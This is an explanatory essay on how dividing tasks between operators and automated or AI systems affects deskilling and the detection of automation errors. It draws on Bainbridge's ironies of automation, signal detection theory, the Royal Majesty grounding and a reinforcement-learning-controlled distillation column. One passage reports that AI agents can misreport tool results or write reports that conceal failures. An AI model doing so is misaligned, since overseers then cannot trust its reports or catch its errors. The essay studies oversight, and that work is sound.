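# Operator roles and AI-driven tasks: how task allocation and deskilling affect the detection of automation errors

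## The operator's job when a machine does part of the task

Pilots, control-room staff, drivers and clinicians now hand parts of their work to automated systems, but they usually remain responsible for the result. They are operators, people responsible for a safety-critical process. For more than forty years, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have asked how well operators notice when the machine goes wrong. That depends in large part on function allocation, the decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines, because the tasks people keep largely determine what they see, practise and know.

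### One control room, before and after

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant separates butadiene from similar hydrocarbons in a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates substances by their boiling points. If the liquid level in the column varies, product quality can suffer. Until 2022, operators kept the level steady by hand. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, they adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes while trying to reuse as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers, which correct a setting when a measurement drifts from its target, had not managed this, partly because the weather kept changing the temperature. In interviews for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the production team recalled a heavy workload, with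 operators having to work out how each valve movement would affect the level and step in often when something disturbed the process. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* notes that results varied with the operator's expertise.

Yokogawa, an automation company, then used a simulator of the plant to train an AI by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score best against a goal. For six months operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. After that the AI moved the valves itself. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or a batch outside specification. Over the following year it used about 40% less steam than manual control had, and it has now run for more than four years.

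The operators are still responsible for the column. They respond to alarms, and they can stop the AI and return to conventional control. The AI must work within fixed limits, and the plant kept its alarms and its interlocks, the devices that automatically block an unsafe action. These protections cover conditions that an engineer foresaw. A valve setting can be within every limit and still be wrong, for example because a sensor has drifted or the feedstock differs from anything in the simulator. Somebody has to notice such errors, and the operators are the people in a position to do so.

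During the 35-day run, operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Such movements are hard to judge because an improvement and a mistake can look alike from the control desk. The team has since grown comfortable with the system, and one member put its reliability at 100%. Yokogawa produced or sponsored both accounts. They are decent evidence that the AI ran well, but neither describes a test of whether operators would spot a bad setting, so they don't show what would happen if it ran badly.

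The Yokkaichi column was run under two divisions of work that recur across industries. The six months in which people reviewed the machine's recommendations were augmentation, where the machine helps a person who still performs the task. Direct control of the valves is replacement, where the machine performs the task and people supervise it, act as a fallback or are absent. Many arrangements lie between the two. For example, *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype assistant that may start some supporting tasks on its own, subject to the controller's veto, while the controller alone keeps aircraft apart.

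Process plants have long been moving toward replacing operators' work with automation. David Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, recalls in Chemical Processing's *Tasks to Activities* that operators once turned valve handles that came through the control-room wall. Automatic controllers took over the handles, and software later took over setting targets for groups of controllers, which left the operator to respond when something went wrong. Strobhar expects people to keep one further task, deciding whether to carry on, cut production or shut down when a unit nears a limit. That decision depends on how well the operator understands what the unit and its automation are doing.

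### Errors and failures

An automation error is a wrong output or action from an automated system that is still running, while an automation failure is a system that has stopped working. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people, involved an automation error. The aircraft's MCAS software was designed to push the nose down when the aircraft came close to a stall. The software ran as programmed, but false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow activated it during otherwise normal climbs. Not all researchers distinguish errors from failures in this way. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) uses "failure" for both broken devices and working automation that does not do its intended job.

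It is useful to distinguish between losing a decision aid and getting wrong advice from it, because people cope with them differently. In the experiment in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, participants ran a simulated process-control task, some with a decision aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. Then the aid unexpectedly either became unavailable or gave wrong advice. Diagnosis suffered in both groups, but wrong advice hurt its accuracy far more. People who lose the aid know they have to make the diagnosis themselves, while people who get wrong advice must first come to doubt it.

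### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of why the job left to the operator is difficult. She wrote it a few years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, recounts that the accident led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators to eliminate human error.

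She argues that a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable will automate as much as possible. But designers make mistakes too, and their mistakes become part of the automation. They also leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate, and the rest of the system may provide little support for these tasks. The operator also has to monitor the automation and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

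Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators did it smoothly in a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and made the process swing around its target. An expert who has spent years watching a controller may have become, in effect, a beginner again. When the process swings, such an operator cannot readily tell whether the plant has a fault or their own last correction was clumsy. The operator also needs more skill than usual during a takeover, because it usually happens when something is already wrong.

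Diagnosis requires knowledge of how the process behaves, and Bainbridge thought that this knowledge weakens in a similar way. People retrieve what they use often. They also build up such knowledge by acting on the process and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching alone does not replace it. Both losses are forms of deskilling: a person loses a skill they once had because a machine now does the work that exercised it. Bainbridge added a worry about the next generation. The first automated plants had former manual operators as their monitors, and so lived off skills that later recruits would never have a chance to acquire. (Strictly, those recruits would not be deskilled, since they would have had nothing to lose.)

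The operator also needs current knowledge of the process, which Bainbridge called "working storage". A person controlling a process by hand keeps an up-to-date mental picture of it, made up of predictions and decisions already taken rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has not had that time and will make decisions with very little information.

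Much of the later research on this point uses the term situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided it into three levels, which slides from the National Academies call perception, understanding and prediction. At a distillation column, an operator might perceive that the liquid level is rising although the outlet valve is open, understand that something is blocking the outflow, and predict that the product will soon be out of specification. Each level depends on the one before, but an operator can read every number correctly and still not understand what is happening.

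Bainbridge argued that monitoring also presents these difficulties, even though the operator only has to watch. Citing experiments from around 1950, she said that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Automatic alarms can replace this constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms are faulty. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

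She thought another problem was more serious. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. When the computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no good standard to judge by. The telephone calls at Yokkaichi are a mild example of the same problem.

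Bainbridge argued from examples and other people's studies, and reported no measurements of her own. She also recognized that her argument applies less in some cases. When shutting a process down is simple and cheap, automatic shutdown removes most of the problem. When a fault develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, no operator could respond in time, so the response has to be automatic. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice during their normal work. The argument therefore applies most strongly to processes that must keep running and whose automation rarely needs an operator to step in. She thought these processes might need the greatest investment in operator training.

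### What AI adds

The automation Bainbridge had in mind mostly kept measurements on target or carried out fixed sequences. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) argues that the old problems all carry over to AI and that AI adds some of its own. AI systems also take on different tasks, such as recognising objects in images, weighing options and proposing explanations. An ordinary controller holds the level in a column, while an AI system may also suggest why the level is drifting. In medicine, an AI system may mark a suspected growth during a colonoscopy. The designers Bainbridge described had left diagnosis and judgement to people. When the machine supplies these as well, the operator gets less practice at the reasoning needed to check it. The check is also less independent than it appears, because people tend to start from the machine's recommendation and organise their search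 for evidence around it.

AI errors are also harder to predict. Engineers can write down that MCAS would act when the measured angle was above a threshold, the autopilot was off and the flaps were in. A system that learned from data has no comparable list of rules, and Endsley points out that even its developers often do not know which features of a situation it is using. Its users must learn from experience what to expect, and a new version can make that knowledge out of date. At Yokkaichi, for example, engineers installed a revised model after the plant's maintenance shutdown in 2022. However, the difference from older automation is one of degree. Pilots have long struggled to work out what mode an autopilot was in and why it had changed, even though its rules were all written down.

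How an error looks also affects whether an operator notices it. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but systems built on large language models, which generate text and code, often fail in ways that are hard to notice. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the overseer of such a system faces long outputs with no single correct answer to compare them against, invented content stated as confidently as fact, and abilities that work in one case and fail in the next without warning. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can also misreport the results of the software tools they use or produce reports that conceal a failure. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley said that people struggle to decide how far to trust a chatbot partly because it mixes correct facts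 with errors.

Some of this evidence should be treated with care. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of their material concerns office work and programming rather than control rooms. Endsley's low estimate of AI's abilities in 2023 quickly became outdated, but her reasoning about oversight does not depend on it. If she is right, greater ability makes the problem worse, because people watch a capable system less closely and know less about where it fails. The plausibility problem also takes a different form in a system like the one at Yokkaichi, which produces valve settings rather than prose. A plausible error there would be a setting well inside the normal range.

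### What an operator needs to catch an error

Keeping a person in the control room does not ensure that they can catch errors. Van Paassen and colleagues borrow the idea of "meaningful human control" from the ethics of automated weapons, and ask whether operators have a real possibility of controlling the outcome. For error detection, it is useful to define a meaningful operator role more narrowly, as one whose tasks give the operator the information, practice, time and authority to detect and correct errors. This is a working definition, not an established term, and a particular job may not meet it.

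To catch an error, an operator needs evidence, attention, skill, and an understanding of the current state of the process. Task allocation can weaken any of these. The display may omit evidence, or the automation itself may hide it. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching the signals that fed MCAS on the two fatal flights. The sensor indicated a dangerous angle from the start, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, so an observer who knew how aircraft fly would have suspected the sensor. The pilots' instruments did not show that signal, and the crews were also occupied with other alarms that the imagined observer would not have had. Bainbridge described a subtler loss of evidence, in which a controller keeps correcting for a developing fault and so holds the readings near normal. No trend appears until the fault is too large for the controller to correct.

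Operators pay attention to what their job requires. One aim at Yokkaichi was to free operators for more valuable tasks, which is a benefit but also means that they look at the column less. Other work competes with checking, and people check a machine less often once it has proved reliable. Operators used to learn the column's present state through the work itself, since someone who adjusts two valves every quarter of an hour can hardly avoid knowing how the column has behaved that morning. Making these adjustments also exercised their skill. An operator who no longer makes them may still see an odd valve movement on the screen and have time to look into it, but may no longer know what setting to expect.

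## What it takes to notice that an automated system is wrong

To catch an error, an operator who sees an odd valve movement still has to decide that it is wrong, act on it and find out what caused it. *Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) calls this process error management and divides it into detecting, understanding and correcting errors. McBride, Rogers and Fisk considered the process poorly understood, so they reviewed the research and grouped the influences on it by whether they come from the automation, the person, the task or the interactions among these.

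Catching an automation error takes five steps. Evidence that does not depend on the machine must reach the operator, who must look at it, compare it with an expectation, judge that a mismatch means an error, and act before the damage is done. If any step fails, the error gets through. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the operator would catch only about 59% of errors.

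### Where detection breaks down

Evidence is independent of a machine only if it could contradict the machine's output. Two screens fed by the same faulty sensor will agree with each other, and both will be wrong. An AI summary can also leave out evidence the operator needs, and an operator who reads only the summary has no way to notice the omission. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four AI models 64 invented radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a more dangerous finding, such as air under pressure around a lung. When asked to report everything significant, the models mentioned the dangerous finding in nearly every case. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in between 8% and 53% of cases, depending on the model. The cases were short texts, and across a wider set of seven models the effect ranged from minimal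 to complete.

A doctor who opens the scan may still miss what it shows. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a matchbook-sized gorilla that the experimenters had added to the image. Many of them had looked straight at it. So displaying evidence to an operator, or even confirming that they looked at it, does not establish that they noticed it.

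The operator also needs an expectation to compare the evidence with. This can come from knowledge of the process, a separate instrument or a rough calculation. It can also come from the machine's own display, often without the operator realising it, and then the comparison is circular.

Small or slow mismatches are harder to notice. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews several decades of research on how people detect faults in automated systems, much of it on pilots and autopilots. In a 1968 simulator study, Vreuls and colleagues introduced autopilot faults during the final approach to landing. When the autopilot drifted at a quarter of a degree per second, pilots missed 5 of 216 cases. When it stopped controlling the aircraft, they missed 39 of 216. Without a warning light, they took about 16 seconds on average to notice that the autopilot had stopped and about 7 seconds to notice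 the drift.

Here the pilots found a failure harder to notice than an error. Unlike people who know they have lost a decision aid, they had to discover the loss. A failed autopilot presumably leaves the aircraft close to its previous path for a while, so pilots see little change. A warning light reduced the number of misses.

Even a clear mismatch may not be an error, because sensors are noisy, processes fluctuate, and an unfamiliar action may be a good one, as the operators at Yokkaichi found. The operator has to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate before objecting.

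Operators also have to notice an error in time to respond, and the errors that are hardest to see tend to use up most of that time. Gawron describes simulator tests in which 24 pilots with between 290 and 10,000 hours of flying experience faced several malfunctions. When the autopilot suddenly rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees per second, they responded within 1 to 5 seconds. When the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level, drifted slowly, they took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes. A four-minute delay would often be acceptable in a distillation column, but not on an approach to landing.

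An operator who detects an error may still misdiagnose it. Some of the pilots in the 1968 study blamed or disconnected the wrong control axis, or switched off the whole autopilot, including the parts that still worked. Operators do not always need a diagnosis before they act, however. At Yokkaichi, they can return the column to conventional control first and look for the cause afterwards. Where no such fallback exists, a wrong diagnosis can do as much harm as a missed error.

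### Hits, misses and false alarms

An operator can mistakenly accept a wrong output or object to a sound one, and reducing one of these mistakes tends to increase the other. In signal detection theory, the standard way of describing such decisions, the first mistake is a miss and the second is a false alarm. Objecting to a wrong output is a hit. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs the operator objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs the operator objects to.

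The theory assumes that every output gives the operator some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more on average, but both kinds vary, so some sound outputs look worse than some wrong ones. The response criterion is the amount of evidence the operator needs before calling something an error. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the operator separates wrong outputs from sound ones. It is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and it can be calculated from the two rates:

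d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half the curve lies below the average, and z(80%) is about 0.84 because 80% of the curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the average. The formula assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of output.

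Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and the operator has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The operator catches 8 of the 10 errors but also objects to about 50 of the 990 sound outputs. Only 8 of the roughly 58 objections, or about 14%, are right. The operator's d′ is 0.842 − (−1.645), or about 2.49.

Most of these objections are wrong even though the operator is fairly good at the task. There are 99 sound outputs for every wrong one, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If only 1 output in 1,000 were wrong, the same operator would be right in less than 2% of objections. With 10 errors in the batch and the hit rate still at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half the objections to be right, which requires a d′ of about 3.25. These calculations leave out any effect that the rarity of errors has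 on people's attention.

Now suppose that after a year of working with the AI, the operator catches only 5 of the 10 errors. They may have lost some of their skill at telling wrong outputs from sound ones, or they may have become more reluctant to object.

| | At the start | Less able to tell | More reluctant to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | about 0.6% |
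| Errors caught, out of 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms, out of 990 sound outputs | about 50 | about 50 | about 6 |
| Share of objections that are right | about 14% | about 9% | about 44% |
| d′ | 2.49 | 1.65 | 2.49 |

A study that counts only hits cannot tell these operators apart, although they need different help. The less able operator may need practice or better information. The reluctant one can separate good from bad as well as before, and may need a lower cost of objecting, such as a manager who does not mind false alarms. (Reluctance can also be reasonable. If each objection takes ten minutes to investigate, 50 false alarms use up more than eight hours.)

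An operator's d′ can also fall without deskilling. If the original operator keeps the same skill and criterion but examines only a random half of the outputs and accepts the rest unread, their hit rate falls to 40% and their false-alarm rate to 2.5%. The d′ calculated over all 1,000 outputs drops to about 1.71, although the operator judges the outputs they read as well as before. To separate lost skill from lost attention, a researcher also has to know which outputs the operator examined, or test the operator on material they must examine.

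All of these quantities are hard to measure in ordinary work when errors are rare. With only 10 errors, an operator whose true hit rate is 80% would catch 6 or fewer about 12% of the time by chance. An operator who caught all 10 would have no finite d′, because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers therefore often plant errors or run simulations to get enough cases, which makes errors more common than they are in real work.

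A 2025 experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* shows that a hit rate without a false-alarm rate can make people seem much better at spotting errors than they are. A decision aid recommended manoeuvres, and participants followed its advice in 75.3% of trials when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong. The difference suggests that they sometimes noticed errors. But if rejecting advice counts as an objection, their hit rate was about 43% and their false-alarm rate about 25%, which gives a d′ of only about 0.5. This figure is rough because it pools the participants, only eight trials had wrong advice, and people may reject advice without thinking it wrong.

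Organizations can change the criterion deliberately. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model reviewers who have had no routine practice and suddenly lose their automated checker. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the reviewers detect 21.5% of errors. If the organization accepts a false-alarm rate of 20%, they detect 50.6% without any gain in skill. In the batch of 1,000 outputs, they would catch about 5 errors instead of 2, but raise roughly 200 false alarms instead of 50. These figures are modeled rather than observed, but any operator with a fixed d′ faces this trade-off. Accepting more false alarms may be worthwhile where a missed error could kill someone and an unnecessary check takes a few minutes.

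False alarms can also slow the response to real faults. Gawron describes an experiment in which false alarms from the equipment led 39 maritime students to inspect the automated systems more often but take longer to solve problems, partly because they dealt with the problems one at a time.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. Unfairness is harder to analyse this way because the calculation requires agreement on which outputs were wrong, and people may disagree about what is fair.

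### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, travelling from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers thought it was in the shipping lanes, about 17 miles from its actual position. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the navigation error to a loose antenna cable.

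About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable came apart and the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates did not correct for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The autopilot kept steering by the wrong but plausible positions, and by the NTSB's count the crew failed to notice this automation error for more than 34 hours.

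The receiver's warning was a one-second chirp, followed by the letters "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that it had no valid satellite position. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, its letters were very small, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them, even though they had been reading coordinates from the same small display every hour to plot the ship's position.

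The positions plotted on the chart each hour came from the GPS receiver, which also supplied the map on the console, so the two matched and the plotting was not an independent check on the navigation system. The autopilot's position alarm was supposed to sound when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both estimates used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The alarm had usually sounded during earlier, brief GPS problems, so its silence on this voyage probably reassured the crew.

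The crew did have independent evidence:

| Source | What it could have shown | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a radio navigation system using stations on land | The ship's true position | The second officer treated it as a backup and did not compare it with the GPS |
| Depth sounder | Water much shallower than in the shipping lanes | Its alarm was still at the harbour setting of 0 metres, instead of the usual 3 |
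| Radar | Nantucket, at the 12-mile setting | The second officer had the only radar in use at the 6-mile setting |
| Buoys | That the ship was not in the lanes | The chief officer took a different buoy for the one he expected, and the second officer never saw the next one |
| Lookouts | Lights and discoloured water that did not belong on the route | The second officer acknowledged their reports but did nothing |

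The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the two positions about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with how far off course the ship must have been by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked the two systems.

The two officers on the last watches made different mistakes. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target at roughly the time and place he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from that one, that happened to appear where he was looking. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he saw no need to confirm it because the displays showed the ship on course. He was comparing the target with an expectation that came from the faulty system, so evidence that could have exposed the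 error seemed to confirm that the ship was on course.

The second officer, who took over at 20:00, faced several mismatches. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then a group of high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the lanes. He also failed to find the next buoy, but when the master (the ship's captain) asked about it, he said he had seen it. He later said that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. He explained away the evidence, which is a failure of judgement in the sense used above. By misinforming the master, he also kept the problem from someone who might have judged it differently. When the lookouts later reported blue and white water dead ahead, he again took no action.

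At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at the 12-mile setting and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He checked the chart and ordered a hard turn, but the ship grounded at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond. Recognising the error took at most a few minutes once somebody looked at the right evidence. The NTSB estimated that a properly set depth alarm might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

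Warnings are easier to recognise after an accident than during a watch. The GPS had been reliable for about three and a half years, and the investigation could not show how often officers had seen something odd on earlier voyages when the GPS was right. One missed error gives no false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate the second officer's d′ or criterion. The NTSB excused him for missing one clue. Nearby fishing boats had radioed a cruise ship at the Royal Majesty's true position, but the call was not urgent, and he had no reason to think it was meant for him. But the investigators thought that the lights and the missing buoy should have outweighed the display.

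The NTSB blamed him only in part. Its probable cause also included the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them properly, and the design of the bridge system. The autopilot received positions from both the GPS and Loran-C but could use only one at a time and never compared them. The NTSB concluded that an alarm sounding when the two positions differed might have prevented the accident.

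## How tasks are divided between people and machines

On the Royal Majesty, a satellite receiver supplied the ship's position, an autopilot steered by it, and the officers had to check both. Designers divide work like this in several ways. They may compare what people and machines do well, automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, or decide how much authority a machine should have at each stage of a task. Only some of these methods require designers to consider how automating a task affects the person who no longer performs it. That effect matters more for catching errors than the choice of who performs the task.

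### Comparing abilities

In 1951 a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts published a report on air navigation and traffic control that included a comparison of people and machines, now called the Fitts list. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) reproduces the original wording, in which people "appear to surpass present-day machines" at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines appear better at responding quickly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. A designer who follows the list gives each task to whichever is better at it.

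The list doesn't clearly show whether a person or a machine should control the distillation column at Yokkaichi. Adjusting the valves is repetitive and requires precision, which suggests a machine, but the task needed a person's judgement until the AI was introduced. The phrase "present-day machines" shows that Fitts's group expected such changes. *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022) describes the list's age as perhaps the most important criticism of it. Engineers now train AI systems to do some tasks the list reserved for people, such as recognising patterns and generalising from examples.

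The Fitts list also leaves out a common operator task, which is watching a machine that is nearly always right. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) counted detecting rare, unexpected events among the weaknesses of air traffic controllers. By the list's logic, designers should hesitate to give this job to a person. They often give it to one anyway, because monitoring is what remains once a machine does everything else.

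### Automating whatever is practical

*Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration* (Knee and Schryver, 1989) uses the term relegation for an approach in which designers automate the functions they can automate economically and leave the rest to the operator. Bainbridge had criticised the result as an arbitrary collection of tasks. Knee and Schryver suggest that designers often lacked the knowledge or resources to consider human performance, and relegation requires little of either.

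Knee and Schryver argue that taking manual work away from operators removes cues they use to diagnose faults. Operators have more time to think, which is an argument for doing this, but less information to work with. The job looks easier to an observer because it involves less physical activity, but the decisions are harder. Knee and Schryver cite earlier work on process control by Crossman, who also found that automatic control reduced routine work and complicated the remaining decisions.

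### Levels and stages of automation

A task does not have to belong entirely to a person or a machine. In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a range of intermediate arrangements. The National Research Council gives the scale in ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
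| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

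The step from level 5 to level 6 is especially important for error detection, because an operator who is too busy or distracted to respond holds the machine up at level 5 but lets it proceed at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the operator can only correct a wrong action, not prevent it, and from level 8 they may not know that the machine has acted.

The scale describes who chooses and carries out an action, but a machine can also change what the operator knows. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. At a distillation column, the stages might be measuring the liquid level, predicting how it will change, choosing a valve setting and moving the valve. An engineer might automate the measurement and prediction almost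 completely but let the operator choose the setting. The degree of automation reflects both how many stages the machine covers and how much authority it has at each.

An error in an early stage can carry through to later ones. If the AI wrongly predicts that the level will fall, an operator who relies on the prediction will choose the wrong setting, even though the operator, not a machine, made the decision.

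More automation of information can also help operators catch errors. The National Research Council's 1998 report, which already separated information from decisions, lists several things a computer can do with raw data. It can compare sensors with each other, which the Royal Majesty's autopilot did not do with its GPS and Loran-C positions. It can also filter the data, either by highlighting the important readings and graying out the others or by removing the others altogether. Both methods direct the operator's attention, but graying out leaves all the evidence on the screen.

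The council was more cautious about automating decisions, and advised less automation where the consequences are uncertain and risky. For example, a computer can hand an aircraft over to another controller with predictable results. The results of an instruction to a pilot are less predictable, because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also proposed a way to choose between designs. Designers should first estimate the effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, skill and complacency (checking a machine less often than its error rate warrants). They should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. These criteria cover much of what error detection depends on, but they do not specify how much loss of skill is acceptable in exchange for, say, a lower workload.

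### Does a machine simply take a person's place?

Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 that methods of this kind wrongly assume that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the job. Automating a task creates new ones, because somebody has to set the machine up, follow what it is doing, decide when to overrule it and coordinate their own actions with it. A list of the original tasks will not include this work. Dekker and Woods applied the objection to levels and stages of automation as well as to the Fitts list. They thought designers should worry less about who does what and more about how people and machines can work well together.

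After the AI was introduced at Yokkaichi, operators had to judge whether a strange valve movement was an improvement and whether to interrupt the AI, which nobody there had needed to do before. Merat and Louw distinguish responsibility, which makes someone accountable for a result, from authority, which determines what they may do. The operators who telephoned a colleague before stopping the AI were responsible for the result but unsure whether they had the authority to stop it. A document stating only that the AI moves the valves would not have revealed this problem.

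Knee and Schryver describe a study by Roth and colleagues that also supports the objection. Technicians diagnosed faults in electromechanical equipment with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. The technicians and the program together performed worse when the technicians had a passive role, such as supplying information or following the program's directions. In practice, the technicians had to help the program with situations it wasn't designed for, and being passive generally kept them from doing so. The program was far simpler than current AI, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but people who use newer systems also have to help with situations the designers didn't plan for.

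Kovesdi and colleagues report several criticisms of the Fitts list, including that it treats cooperation as an either-or choice and ignores context, but note that specialists still consider it a useful starting point. The usual reply to such criticisms is that designers still have to choose a design and need some way to compare the options. One method built on the Fitts list appears in NUREG/CR-3331, a 1983 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Designers estimate how well a person and a machine would each perform a function and plot the two estimates against each other. If one would perform it unacceptably, the function has to go to the other. If both would perform it well, designers choose whichever is slightly better, or either one if the difference is negligible. Another method, by David Meister, gives each design weighted scores for factors such as cost, reliability and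 the staff it requires, and adds them up. These estimates can be wrong, but writing them down lets other people challenge them.

Dekker and Woods give a good reason to distrust a comparison that leaves out the work of supervision, but designers can include that work when they compare designs.

### Three designs for one column

Suppose engineers are considering three designs for a column like the one at Yokkaichi, where the valves need a new setting about every 15 minutes, or 32 times in an eight-hour shift. In one design, the AI displays and summarises the state of the column, and the operator chooses the settings. In another, the AI recommends each setting and the operator accepts or changes it, much as operators did during the six-month trial. In the last, the AI announces each setting and applies it after two minutes unless the operator stops it. This is level 6 on the scale. (The real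 AI has direct control of the valves, which is probably closer to level 7.)

| | AI displays and summarises | AI recommends | AI acts unless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence the operator still sees | The readings needed to choose a setting, unless the summary replaces them | The same readings if the screen shows them, but the operator can respond without looking | The same readings if the screen shows them, but no routine task requires looking |
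| Decisions the operator still makes | What the readings mean, with the AI's help, and every valve setting | Whether to accept each setting, and what to use instead | Whether to object, and what to do after objecting |
| Practice the operator still gains | Choosing 32 settings a shift and seeing the results | Judging 32 settings a shift, but choosing one only after rejecting the AI's or by working it out first | Very little, except after a veto or during manual control |
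| Time left to intervene | Until the operator acts on a wrong summary, and then until the column leaves its safe range | As long as the operator takes to respond, although the column keeps changing | Two minutes before the valve moves, and then until the column leaves its safe range |

Suppose the level sensor drifts, so that it reads further and further below the true level. Reducing the outflow keeps the displayed level steady while liquid slowly builds up in the column. The level display looks normal, but the flow meters show more liquid entering than leaving.

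An operator who chooses the settings would find that holding the displayed level now takes a smaller outflow than usual. That might make them suspicious, or they might simply correct for it, as a controller would. An operator who reviews recommendations would see an outflow setting that is slightly low but well inside the normal range, and they would find it odd only if they had their own idea of what it should be. How operators accept a recommendation may also matter. At Yokkaichi they typed the accepted settings into the control system, so they had to read the numbers. With an "accept" button, they could have accepted the settings without reading them.

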